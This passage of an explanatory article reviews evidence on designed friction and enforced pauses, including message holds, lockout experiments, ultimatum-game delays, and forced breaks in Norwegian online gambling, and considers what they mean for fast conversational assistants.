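# Designed friction and enforced pauses as safeguards in fast conversational interfaces

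## What is designed friction, and how could a pause prevent harm?

Designed friction is a delay, break or extra step built into a system to make people slow down or reconsider before acting. Most software is designed to reduce clicks and waits, because people dislike obstacles and may leave when they meet one. The case for friction is that a system that makes everything easy also makes it easy to do something rash. Legislators have required pauses before gun purchases, regulators have required them in online gambling, and app makers have added them to social media. Conversational AI systems, which answer within a second or two, are a newer place to try them.

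Suppose a woman driving home is furious with her brother over money. She dictates a message to the voice assistant in her car, and it goes out the moment she stops talking. By dinner she regrets sending it. If she had written a letter, she would have needed paper, a stamp and a walk to the postbox, and the anger might have passed on the way. The postbox may have calmed people down, though nobody invented it for that purpose, and the assistant removes that effect. A designer could try to restore it by having the assistant ask "Send it?" and wait for a yes, or hold the message for ten seconds or until the next morning.

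Researchers have tried something close to a ten-second pause on Facebook, with a countdown between the click on "post" and the post itself. *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction* (Gould, Chuang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the countdown prevented accidental posts, but some users liked it while others found it irritating, and anyone in a hurry could force the post through. A pause that catches accidental posts may not stop angry messages, though, because the sender means them at the time.

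### The forms friction takes

Gould and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no settled definition of friction, and they leave open whether a friction has to work to count as one. The broad definition, which counts frictions whether or not they work, is more useful here because their effectiveness is in dispute.

Forms of designed friction differ in whether the person can skip them and how long they last. An interruption prompt is a message that breaks into an activity and that the person can usually dismiss at once. An enforced pause is a period during which the person cannot proceed. Latency, the time between the end of a person's input and the start of the system's reply, counts as designed friction only when a designer deliberately lengthens it. A waiting period is a required delay, often of days, before a purchase or action takes effect. People sometimes call this a cooling-off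 period, but that term more properly means a time after a purchase when the buyer may cancel. The difference matters for anyone prone to inertia, because a buyer keeps the goods by doing nothing during a cooling-off period but has to come back after a waiting period to get them.

| Length | The person can skip it | The person cannot skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a second or two | A spoken "one moment" that the person can talk over | Added latency before a chatbot's reply |
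| Seconds | A countdown with a "post now" button | A Confirm button that stays dead for three seconds |
| Minutes | A reminder to take a break | A forced break in online gambling |
| Days | A draft the writer chooses to sleep on | A waiting period before a buyer can collect a gun |

Enforced pauses are older than computers. After a rail crash at Welwyn Garden City, north of London, in 1935, British railways introduced the Welwyn Winder, a device that made a signalman turn a handle for a couple of minutes before it released the signalling equipment. The delay was meant to give him time to think about what he was about to do. In *Now Check Your Input*, Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016) ask why the delay was two minutes rather than one or three, and what would happen if the signalman read the newspaper while he wound.

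Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, classify friction by its purpose along two axes. One runs from inhibiting action to stimulating it, and the other from pursuing an existing goal to seeing new possibilities. The four resulting categories are self-control, interrupting autopilot, prompting people to act, and giving up some efficiency to explore. Waiting periods, time-outs for angry people, and oversight by others fall under self-control. Chen and Schmidt also distinguish hard friction, such as a physical barrier or a software rule, from soft friction, which works through attitudes and social norms.

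The model is a useful reminder that some friction has nothing to do with restraint, but its categories are hard to apply consistently. X's prompt to read an article before sharing it falls under self-control, while a Google tool that asks people to reconsider a potentially harmful comment falls under stimulating action, even though the two do much the same job. Designers also can't work out how long a pause should be from its purpose alone.

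Some friction adds effort more than delay. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 designs from 24 recent papers. Most made the user contribute something, restricted access to content, or changed the system's output. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) counts even a clarifying question as "positive friction" if it slows a dialogue to get a better result in the long run. The system in *Who Thinks First?* (2026) unlocks its AI features as the user engages with the task, instead of after a fixed wait.

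Chen and Gero also tried withholding a chatbot's whole reply until a waiting period ended. They dropped the idea because a long lockout seemed out of proportion to one short turn in a chat and risked feeling like a punishment. However, they were designing for people who want help with writing, and they allow that such delays may suit cases where the aim is to discourage use. Stopping a threat or a ruinous purchase is closer to those cases.

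### Four ways a pause could work

A hot state is a passing condition, such as anger, craving or despair, in which a person chooses differently than they would when calm. A strong craving, for example, can crowd out almost every other goal. People in a hot state tend to underestimate how much it affects them and to assume they will go on wanting what they want now. Calm people similarly underestimate how much being provoked would change their behavior. The woman in the car thinks her brother is a thief and doesn't see that her mood will pass, so she will see no reason to take a pause she can skip.

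If she can't skip the pause, her anger may simply fade while she waits, even if she spends the time driving and listening to the radio instead of thinking about the message. If pauses work this way, they have to outlast the anger, so ten seconds should achieve little and a few hours much more, with no further benefit once she is calm. They would help people whose anger is temporary, but not those with a standing grievance.

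She might instead reread the message, picture her brother's face, remember that he paid for the car, and reconsider. Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) base their case for friction on this idea in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*. They borrow psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and propose "microboundaries", small obstacles before an action that prompt a switch from fast to slow thinking. Seconds could be enough for that, but only if the person knows what the decision is and keeps their mind on it.

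The best evidence in these sources on how long a pause should last comes from a tedious copying task. Gould and colleagues had 33 students copy six-digit numbers, while the software secretly swapped two digits in some of them. It then disabled the Confirm button for zero, three or six seconds. Students corrected 34% of the planted errors with no lockout, 62% with three seconds and 65% with six, so nearly all of the gain came from the first three seconds. When the researchers repeated the task online, where participants had other browser tabs to look at, longer lockouts still helped a little but also led people to switch to other activities. According to the fitted model, a participant would switch less than once over the whole session only if the lockouts lasted about half a second or less, and close to ten times if they lasted nine seconds.

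Distraction can therefore help show whether the pause works because the woman's anger fades or because she reconsiders. Thinking about something else does no harm, and may help, if her anger only needs time to fade, but it stops the pause from working if she needs to reconsider.

Hassle is a cruder mechanism. Every extra step takes effort, and some people will give up rather than complete it. The length of a pause matters here only because waiting is a nuisance, so a tedious form could work as well as a ten-minute wait. The outcome depends on how much the person wants to act, regardless of whether the act is impulsive or harmful. A tiresome confirmation step will stop a half-hearted apology as well as a half-hearted insult. Cox and colleagues give the example of a credit card frozen in a block of ice, which its owner can still use after thawing it. They present the thaw as time to think,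 but presumably some owners leave the card frozen because thawing it is too much trouble.

The fourth way a pause could prevent harm is by giving someone else time to step in. A shop can run a check, a sister can telephone, or a bank can query a payment. The right length depends on how fast other people notice and respond, so it is more likely to be hours than seconds, and the pause is useless if nobody else knows about it. However, it can protect a victim from someone who is calm and has made up their mind, while the other three ways offer little protection against that person.

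Real pauses combine these mechanisms. A waiting period for guns could work through all four, so evidence that it saves lives would be only weak evidence that a ten-second hold on a message prevents harm. The hold is too short for anger to subside, and no third party is watching.

### A worked example of present bias

Economists have a compact way to describe the pull of the immediate. In the formula that *Temptation* (2024) credits to the economist David Laibson, a person at time 0 values a stream of payoffs as

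U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the payoff now, u₁ the payoff one period later, and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks a payoff by the same proportion for each further period of delay. The factor β applies once, to all later payoffs. When β is below 1, the person has present bias, meaning they give immediate payoffs full weight and all later ones an extra markdown.

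Let β be 0.6, and let δ be 1, since ordinary impatience hardly matters over a day or two. When the message reaches her brother, the woman gains 10 from telling him what she thinks. She loses 14 the next day from the quarrel.

If the message goes out immediately, she values sending it at 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6. That is above zero, so she sends it.

Now suppose the assistant delivers every message a day after she approves it. The satisfaction comes tomorrow and the quarrel the day after, so both get the markdown, and sending the message is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 14 = −2.4. She doesn't send it. She is as angry as before and has had no new thoughts, but the delay between choosing and receiving has moved the satisfaction out of the present, which is enough to reverse her choice.

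By contrast, a man who has spent a month deciding to threaten a former business partner values the partner's fear at 20 and puts the cost to himself at 14. The threat is worth 20 − 8.4 = 11.6 to him if he sends it at once and 12 − 8.4 = 3.6 if it is held for a day, so he sends it either way. In general, when δ is 1, a person acts at once if the benefit exceeds β times the cost, and still acts under the delay if the benefit exceeds the full cost. The delay therefore prevents only acts whose benefit falls between those two thresholds, here 8.4 and 14. The cost also includes only what the actor minds, so the partner's fear counts only as a benefit.

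The delay has to come at the right point. Suppose the assistant makes the woman wait a day and *then* asks whether to send the message immediately. By then the satisfaction is immediate again, the sum is back to 1.6, and she says yes. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) point out in *Waiting to Choose* that, without some way to commit in advance, present bias gives no reason for a wait before the choice to have any effect. They report that such waits do change behaviour, and if so, something other than β must be responsible.

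In the same example, that something could be her anger fading overnight. The satisfaction might then be worth 4 instead of 10, and 4 − 8.4 is well below zero. If she reconsiders and sees that the harm from the quarrel would be 20, she gets 10 − 12 = −2. An immediate nuisance of 2 also lowers her total to just below zero, at −0.4, but leaves the man with the grudge at 9.6. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that a sister steps in.

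Imas and colleagues point to a 2007 experiment by McClure and colleagues, in which people choosing among rewards at zero, ten and twenty minutes showed clear present bias. When the experimenters delayed every reward by ten minutes, the bias was no longer detectable. That suggests a hold of minutes could work as well as a hold of a day, at least for small rewards that people consume on the spot. Anger may differ. If the woman's satisfaction comes from saying the words aloud, and not from her brother hearing them, delaying delivery won't postpone that satisfaction, although she could still cancel the message afterward.

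### How to tell whether a pause prevented anything

People who choose to use a pause probably differ from people who don't. They may already be more careful, so comparing the two groups would make the pause look more effective than it is. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning the pause by chance. In their online experiment, Gould and colleagues recruited 202 people and randomly assigned two to each of 101 lockout lengths, from zero to ten seconds, so careful and careless typists were equally likely to get any length. If errors fall as the lockouts lengthen, by more than chance would explain, the lockouts are the cause.

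Imas and colleagues gave some participants the details of a choice and then made them wait an hour before choosing. Another group also waited an hour, but learned the details only afterwards. Only the first group could think about the choice during the wait, so a difference between the groups suggests an effect of deliberation rather than of the delay itself.

Laws are hard to randomise, so when one state introduces a pause and its neighbour doesn't, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the first state with the change in the second. For example, state A might order messaging services to hold every message for ten minutes, and harassment complaints there might fall from 200 to 150 per 100,000 people. In state B, which has no such rule, they might fall from 180 to 160. Based on a before-and-after comparison in A, the rule's estimated effect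 would be 50 fewer complaints per 100,000 people. Based on a comparison of the two states after the change, it would be 10 fewer. Difference-in-differences subtracts B's fall of 20 from A's fall of 50, giving an estimate of 30 fewer.

That estimate assumes that complaints in A would also have fallen by 20 without the rule, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether complaints in the two states rose and fell together in earlier years, but that check doesn't help if A's police also started a campaign against harassment in the same month as the rule.

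Displacement, in which the harmful act moves to another place, product or method that has no pause, can also distort the estimate. If harassers in A switch to telephone calls and the complaints data cover only messages, the fall in complaints overstates the fall in harassment. If they move their activity to B, complaints there rise, which makes the rule in A look even more effective by comparison.

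A related problem is that people are good at finding workarounds. On one hospital ward that replaced manual data entry with barcode readers, researchers counted 31 workarounds, some for emergencies and damaged labels. Tesla's driver-assistance system sounds an alert when it detects no hands on the wheel, and Chen and Schmidt report that drivers have avoided the alert by using weights and even oranges. In the number-copying experiment, one student discovered on the 70th trial that it was possible to type a single digit, skip to the checking stage, and enter the other five there.

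A short trial can also miss habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a prompt or warning they see repeatedly. Computer users get so used to security warnings that they click through them out of habit. An effect measured in the first week may be gone by the third month. Cox and colleagues listed habituation as future work in 2016, and Gould and colleagues still listed it as an open question in 2021.

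Even a well-run trial can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. Suppose the assistant blocks any second message to the same person for half an hour. The woman, who would have sent her brother four angry messages fifteen minutes apart, now sends the same four half an hour apart. The gap between messages has doubled, as the rule guaranteed, but her brother still reads all four. Or she might send only two messages, each twice as cruel. A study has to measure both the number of harmful acts and their severity, across every channel she could use, and run long enough to include the postponed ones.

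People's reports that a pause helped them don't reliably show that it did. In the online number-copying experiment, participants tended to agree strongly that they had used the lockout to check their input, and to agree that they would have been less accurate without the chance to check. But 49 of the 195 participants whose data the researchers kept caught none of the planted errors.

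## Does time to think change what people choose, and does it calm anger?

Waiting can change people's choices even when they aren't angry. Experiments on patience are a good way to study this because researchers can control what people know before they wait and how long they wait.

### Waiting to choose between now and later

Imas and colleagues hired 122 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $20 each for about three hours. Participants counted the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took roughly a minute per table. Each person divided the tables between two one-hour work periods, and putting tables off usually meant doing more of them. Under the terms that penalized delay most, a person could do either 40 tables in the first period or 60 in the second. Nobody could leave early by working fast, so people were choosing only how much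 dull work to do and when.

People who chose on the spot put an average of about 30 tables in the first period, and 46% of the time they chose to do the whole job then. People who learned the terms and waited an hour before choosing put an average of about 35 tables there, 17% more, and chose to do the whole job then 73% of the time. Waiting an hour without knowing the terms had no detectable effect.

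A fourth group chose immediately, but for work that started an hour later. Present bias should have affected them little, because both work periods were in the future. They moved only about one extra table into the first period, compared with five for the people who waited to choose. Delaying the decision thus had a larger effect than delaying the work, whereas in the angry-message calculation only delaying delivery changed the woman's choice.

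It is less clear that the wait made anyone more patient. When putting work off carried no penalty, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Imas and colleagues also offered everyone a choice between 40 tables in the first period and 35 in the second, and 45% chose the five extra tables to get the job over with. The people who had waited were, if anything, more willing to put that job off, though the difference could easily be chance. An hour's wait may simply have helped people notice which option involved less work.

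A second experiment, with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, ruled out advice from others during the hour as an explanation. The researchers banned phones and conversation, and participants mostly watched videos or read. The wait still increased the work done early by 14%. Right after choosing, participants answered trick questions that catch people who go with the first answer that comes to mind. On the best-known set of three questions, those who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers and those who hadn't averaged 1.97, so the wait had not made people more thoughtful in general.

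Imas and colleagues conclude that people used the time to think about the particular choice ahead of them. That is plausible, but nobody observed the thinking. Participants were watching films or, in the online version, cooking dinner, so any deliberation was probably brief and scattered.

The same researchers tested a one-day wait at a grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for a bag of cassava flour, a staple food there. The coupon's value rose by one bag for each day the customer kept it, up to five. Some customers could redeem it immediately, while others had to wait until the next day and had their whole schedule moved back by a day. On the earliest date available to them, 25% of those who could redeem immediately took a single bag, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

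This result is harder to interpret. Customers who could redeem at once were already in the store, while everyone else had to make another trip whichever day they chose. Some customers may also have doubted that the store would honor the coupon later. Among customers who did not redeem on the first date, those with the enforced wait redeemed about 0.7 days sooner than those without it. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, because people who resist flour they could have immediately are probably more patient to begin with.

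In *When waiting to choose increases patience*, Dai and Fishbach (2013) found a similar pattern with a longer delay. People who learned about a decision a month in advance made more patient choices about lotteries for money or durable goods. But as Imas and colleagues point out, during that month people could have talked to friends, learned something relevant or just got used to waiting.

The evidence on patience covers delays of an hour, a day and a month, but not delays of seconds. Imas and colleagues leave open how long a waiting period has to be, whether it helps to suggest that people think during it, and whether the effect wears off with repeated use.

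### Do people become less generous when they think?

Experiments on cooperation use delays of seconds, and for a while their results suggested that thinking makes people more selfish. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported ten studies in which people who decided faster were more cooperative. They proposed that people cooperate out of habit because it benefits them in daily life, but when they deliberate, they realize they can get away with selfishness in an anonymous game. If that were right, a ten-second pause before a message or a payment might do some harm.

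In one of the ten studies, experimenters put students in groups of four and gave each student $4. Students could keep the money or put some or all of it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally among the group. Every two cents contributed gave each member one cent, so a student earned the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything. The experimenters told some students to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least ten seconds before deciding.

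*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) repeated this experiment in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. The laboratories registered their plans in advance, and David Rand helped design the protocol. Students under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than students who had to wait, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. By the same calculation, students under time pressure in the original experiment contributed 8.6 points more, but that interval also includes zero.

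However, that result included every participant. The original study had dropped those who broke the time rule, and when Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, a difference of 10.37 points appeared. Two-thirds of the students under time pressure had taken longer than ten seconds, while only 7.5% of those told to wait had failed to wait.

A made-up example shows how dropping people can create a false effect. Suppose 100 people get the time limit and another 100 get the forced wait. In each group, 50 are quick deciders who give 70% of their money, and 50 are slow deciders who give 50%. The clock doesn't change what anyone gives, so both groups average 60%. The researcher then drops everyone who broke the timing rule. All the slow deciders miss the ten-second limit, which leaves only the quick ones, averaging 70%. Waiting ten seconds is easy, so the other group keeps all its members and still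 averages 60%. The researcher wrongly concludes that time pressure raises giving by ten percentage points.

Excluding people for something they did after random assignment undoes the benefit of randomizing. A company would make the same mistake if it compared users who waited through a pause with all users who never got one, because only the first group would exclude impatient people.

Including everyone can also mislead, because when many people ignore an instruction, the average understates its effect on those who follow it. If nobody had complied, the comparison wouldn't test time pressure at all. But here the instructions roughly doubled the time people took. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the average decision took between 11 and 16 seconds under time pressure and between 22 and 34 seconds with the forced wait. Contributions still didn't change.

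A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand, which Bouwmeester and colleagues describe, covered 51 studies and 15,850 people and reported a positive link between intuition and cooperation in games where selfishness always pays. Among the studies that used time pressure, the difference was 4.3 points with rule-breakers dropped and 1.3 points with everyone included. Andersen, Gneezy and colleagues announced another null result in the title of their 2018 paper, *Allowing for reflection time does not change behavior in dictator and cheating games*. (In a dictator game, one person simply decides how much of a sum to give to another.)

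A pause of about ten seconds probably doesn't make people more selfish, which is somewhat reassuring for designers, though there is no sign that it makes them kinder. But these students were deciding what to do with a few dollars and nobody had provoked them, so the result may not apply to someone in a rage.

### Does anger fade in the ultimatum game?

The ultimatum game comes closer to anger. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum such as €10. The other, the responder, can accept or reject the offer, and if they reject it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept €1, yet people usually reject offers that low.

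*Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining* (2011) describes earlier research in which rejections often followed anger at an offer that seemed unfair. In other studies it reviews, responders accepted unfair offers almost every time if rejecting them would have cost the proposer nothing. Rejection therefore looks like a way to hurt the proposer at one's own expense, and so a rough laboratory equivalent of the message to the brother.

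The most dramatic result for a short delay comes from *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), an experiment with 168 students at Maastricht University. Every responder saw the offer immediately. Half answered right away and then filled in a questionnaire, and the other half filled in the questionnaire first, which delayed their answer by about ten minutes. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of €1 and 16% accepted €2. With it, 66% accepted €1 and 75% accepted €2. The delay made no clear difference to higher offers.

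The questionnaire's topic didn't seem to matter. One version asked about preferences such as the student's favorite color, another set intelligence-test puzzles, and a third asked for opinions about social justice, which might have been expected to keep the grievance alive. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly, although splitting a small sample three ways leaves little chance of detecting a difference.

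The sample is small. Each condition had 84 students playing in pairs, so only 42 were responders, and only some of those received a low offer. The difference for €2 offers just reaches conventional significance (p = 0.048). The direction is believable, but a ten-minute questionnaire is unlikely to turn almost universal rejection into two-thirds acceptance every time.

Longer delays have had less effect. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001), in *Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game*, made responders wait an hour and found no reduction in rejections.

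Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a 24-hour delay in an online experiment with 1,250 people. They call the delay a cooling-off period, although it comes before the final decision. Proposers could offer to split ten units equally or to keep eight and give the responder two. Responders gave an answer, then learned they could change it, and a day later received an email asking for their final decision.

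The researchers paid some pairs one euro in cash per unit. Other pairs received one lottery ticket per unit, worth a euro on average, with a chance at one of six €500 prizes. The tickets were a cheap way to make the stakes feel high. With cash, the share of unfair offers that responders rejected barely changed, from 42.6% at first to 39.4% a day later. With lottery tickets, it fell from 27.7% to 20.5%, a result that would occur by chance about 3% of the time under a one-sided test.

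Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people think the stakes are high, but the number of people who changed their minds makes that conclusion look less certain.

| Payment | Rejected the unfair offer at first | Accepted it a day later | Accepted the unfair offer at first | Rejected it a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | 9 | 54 | 6 |
| Lottery tickets | 31 | 11 | 81 | 3 |

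Nine people softened with cash and eleven with lottery tickets, while six hardened with cash and three with lottery tickets. Much of the difference between the two treatments comes from the people who hardened. With so few people, a significant drop in one treatment and an insignificant one in the other is weak evidence that the stakes made the difference. It's also notable that nine people accepted an unfair offer, slept on it and then decided to give up the money.

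### Why the delays had different effects

The ten-minute delay had the largest effect, the one-hour delay had none, and the one-day delay had a small effect in one of two treatments. The length of the delay alone doesn't explain this pattern. If anger simply faded with time, an hour should calm people at least as well as ten minutes, and a day should work better still.

Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet answered when the wait began, while Oechssler and colleagues asked people to revise an answer they had already given. Oechssler and colleagues suggest that their design understates the effect of cooling off, because people don't like to contradict themselves. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) raise the opposite concern, that asking people to reconsider makes them more likely to change their answers regardless of the delay. Both could be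 true. A designer faces a similar choice between holding a message before the sender presses the button and offering to recall it afterwards, and these experiments can't settle which would work better.

What people did during the wait also differed. People filling in a questionnaire had their minds occupied for ten minutes, while those with a free day could return to the insult whenever they liked. Small samples alone would also produce some disagreement between studies. Ferguson and colleagues counted eight earlier studies of time constraints in the ultimatum game and called the results mixed, since some found more acceptance after longer delays and others found no effect. They point to wide variation in sample sizes, instructions, offers and lengths of delay.

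"Immediate" answers also varied in how long they took. Oechssler and colleagues timed the first answers of people who did poorly on the trick questions, whom they describe as impulsive. Those who rejected an unfair offer took a median of 56 seconds with cash and 114 seconds with lottery tickets, which is already more time to think than most software pauses would add.

There is little direct evidence that the anger itself faded. Oechssler and colleagues asked responders how they had felt when making their final decision, and even after 24 hours, people with an unfair offer reported more anger and envy than people with a fair one. The researchers didn't measure this on the first day, so the anger may have been fading, but it hadn't gone. Nine of the eleven people who softened in the lottery treatment said, in some form, that two tickets are better than none. One said that the initial rejection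 came from a wish to get back at the proposer and that reason prevailed later. These explanations sound more like reconsidering than calming down, though people's accounts of their own choices may not be accurate.

Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, looked at feelings more closely. Delay again went with fewer rejections in the ultimatum game. In a follow-up study, it also went with more satisfaction and less disappointment, which fits the idea that people calm down. But feeling better doesn't seem to explain why people accepted more offers, because more satisfied responders were *more* likely to reject. The link between disappointment and rejection was complicated.

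Neo and colleagues also tested a delay in the investment game, where one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to give back. The delay had no effect there. That is reassuring, because a designer would want a pause to weaken the urge to punish but not the urge to repay a kindness.

However, fewer rejections may not always mean less harm. In Grimm and Mengel's experiment, the most profitable offer was €5 when responders answered at once and €1 when they had to wait. Proposers knew about the delay and offered somewhat less when there was one. The threat of an angry rejection protects responders from bad offers, and a pause weakens that threat. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when people can't react until Monday. A pause imposed on someone with a legitimate complaint could likewise benefit whoever treated them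 badly.

Letting people say what they feel is an alternative to making them wait. *Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining* reports a 2005 study by Xiao and Houser in which some responders could send the proposer a message along with their decision. They rejected unfair offers significantly less often than responders who couldn't. Some rejections therefore seem to be a way of telling the proposer off, which people can do in a message without giving up the money. This complicates the case for holding back angry messages, since sending one may sometimes take the place of doing something worse.

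### Can a pause make people angrier?

The time limits in most ultimatum-game studies range from minutes to a day. Ferguson and colleagues tested enforced pauses closer to what an app might use. They showed 204 students a series of 64 offers, supposedly from 64 other students, and disabled the response keys for one, two, eight or fifteen seconds. At the end, they paid each student according to one of the decisions.

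When the offer was mildly unfair, at 60:40, students tended to accept it if they could answer quickly, and longer waits led to *more* rejections. When the proposer wanted to keep 90%, students who answered quickly tended to reject the offer, and the extra seconds didn't make students more willing to accept it.

The result contradicts the idea that a few seconds of delay will reliably make people milder, although the students were making 64 decisions in a row about small sums, which is different from responding to a real insult. It suggests that the effect depends on a person's first impulse. Someone inclined to let an insult go may do better without a pause.

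It may matter that the offer stayed on the screen in capital letters throughout the delay, and that responders had nothing else to do. Grimm and Mengel directed their responders' attention elsewhere. Waiting idly in front of an insult makes it easy to ruminate, or go over a grievance again and again. Rumination is the main alternative to the idea that time calms people. If rumination is common, a pause gives anger time to grow, and pauses that keep the provocation in view are the most likely to backfire.

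The psychologist Brad Bushman tested rumination in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002). He provoked 600 students with insulting criticism of an essay they had written. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a control group sat quietly for two minutes. The students who thought about their critic were the angriest. They were also the most aggressive when given a chance to blast the critic with noise, while the control group was the least aggressive.

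This partly supports both sides of the argument. Dwelling on the insult made things worse, but the students who sat still for two minutes, free to dwell on it if they wanted, did best. An empty pause was at least better than hitting something. No group answered the critic without a pause, so the experiment can't show whether two quiet minutes were better than none.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Kjærvik and Bushman, covering 154 studies and about 10,000 people, found that activities that lower physical arousal, such as slow breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression. Activities that raise it, such as jogging or hitting a bag, had no effect on average. Calming activities might therefore be a useful way to fill a pause. But the studies mostly tested exercises that people practiced deliberately, so the benefits may not extend to a countdown on a screen.

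Rumination would also explain why nine people in the study by Oechssler and colleagues accepted an unfair offer and rejected it the next day, but so would ordinary inconsistency, since people asked the same question twice sometimes give different answers for no particular reason. A better test would randomly assign people to wait either with the provocation in front of them or with something else to do, keeping the offers and the length of the wait the same. The difference between Ferguson's students and Grimm and Mengel's is in the direction rumination predicts, but the two experiments differ in nearly everything else.

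### Breaks and silences between people

A break could have more effect in an argument than in the ultimatum game, where a responder reacts once to a stranger. In an argument, each person's anger feeds the other's, and a break would interrupt that exchange.

In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* (2024), McCurry, May and Donaldson tested whether forced breaks reduce aggression between partners. For this test, 81 couples played a competitive game in which the winner of a round chose how loud a blast of unpleasant noise the other would hear, and the volume served as the measure of aggression. In some rounds, the players had to wait 5, 10 or 15 seconds before they could respond. The breaks reduced aggression when negative emotion was high but made little difference otherwise. A 5-second break worked about as well as a 15-second one.

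This is the most encouraging result for short pauses, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that anger needs time to fade. A short break may instead stop people from reflexively answering one blast with another. The number-copying experiment described earlier showed a similar pattern, with nearly all the benefit coming in the first three seconds.

The result may not hold in real quarrels. The partners traded noises in a game with fixed turns, and neither could shout over the break, leave the room or resume the quarrel later. The experiment measured aggression only during the session, so it doesn't show whether couples who had breaks went on to have a better evening. Five seconds is one length tested in one kind of game. The students in Ferguson's study also waited for seconds, and waiting made them less forgiving of small slights.

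Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues studied silences of at least three seconds in recordings of simulated job negotiations (*Silence Is Golden*, 2022). These silences tended to come before moments when the two sides found a deal that was better for both. When the researchers then instructed some negotiators to use silence, those negotiations created more joint value. They argue that a pause interrupts the assumption that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and puts people in a more deliberative frame of mind.

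The instruction matters because the recordings alone could mislead. People may fall silent because they are already working on a good idea. Telling negotiators to pause avoids that problem, but it also means that at least one person at the table knew what the silence was for and could use it to think. The negotiators also had something to gain from a deal. The woman in the car isn't looking for a deal with her brother, and she might use a three-second pause from the assistant to think of something worse to say.

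## What do forced breaks and slower games do to gambling?

Online gambling is a tougher test of pauses than a laboratory game because people play with their own money and many badly want to continue. Operators also record the time and size of every bet, so researchers don't have to rely on gamblers' memories. Long sessions can put gamblers into a trance-like state that researchers call dissociation. Supporters of forced breaks hope that interrupting play will end that state and let people reconsider whether to continue.

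### A randomised trial in Norway

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, used a pop-up with a countdown to stop players from betting for 90 seconds after about an hour of gambling on its website. In April and May 2020, Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues tested longer breaks there for *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (2021). They randomly assigned players to breaks of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, and added a logout button to the pop-up. About 60% of players stayed in a control group with the existing 90-second break and no button, because nobody knew how customers would react to longer breaks. Players couldn't avoid the break by opening a second session.

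The main outcome was how long players stayed away after the forced break ended. The researchers also compared how much each player bet in the hour before the break and in the hour after returning.

| Forced break | Half had bet again within | Three-quarters had bet again within | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, no logout button | 0.5 minutes | 2.2 minutes | −20.4% |
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | −19.2% |
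| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes | −19.1% |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes | −17.3% |

After a forced break, the amount bet fell by about a fifth in every group here, and the length of the break made no clear difference. People didn't come back and bet more to make up for lost time, which is one worry about forced breaks. But the breaks probably didn't cause the fall. They tended to interrupt unusually heavy gambling, and an unusually heavy hour is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

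It is less clear why the longer breaks kept people away. If players were using the time to reconsider, seeing how much they had lost that day should have kept them away longer. Some groups saw their bets, winnings and net result on the pop-up but stayed away no longer than the others. Another group saw the same figures during a 90-second break with no countdown, and their median pause was 1.0 minutes instead of 0.6.

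A simple explanation for both results is that gamblers get distracted during the break. Fifteen minutes is long enough to make tea and start watching something, and without a countdown they don't know when to return to the game. Distraction was a drawback in the number-copying experiment, but it may account for most of the benefit here.

The logout button had a small effect. The control group and the other 90-second group differed only in the button, and Hopfgartner and colleagues estimate that it lengthened the pause by 24%. The typical pause was about half a minute, so that is roughly seven seconds.

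### What the percentages mean in minutes

In a second paper on the trial, *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, the same team (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) started with 23,234 players who had at least one forced break between mid-March and the end of July 2020. They kept the 12,510 who had breaks both before and during the trial, and split them into a "hurried" half and an "unhurried" half by how quickly they had gone back to betting before it began. With 15-minute breaks, the time players stayed away rose by 1,863% in the hurried half and 966% in the unhurried half.

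These numbers are huge because the starting points were tiny. Before the trial, the median pause was 0.17 minutes for hurried players and 1.40 minutes for unhurried ones, or about 10 and 84 seconds. Neither figure can include the forced break, which alone lasted 90 seconds. An increase of 1,863% means multiplying by 19.63, and an increase of 966% means multiplying by 10.66:

Hurried: 0.17 × 19.63 ≈ 3.3 minutes

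Unhurried: 1.40 × 10.66 ≈ 14.9 minutes

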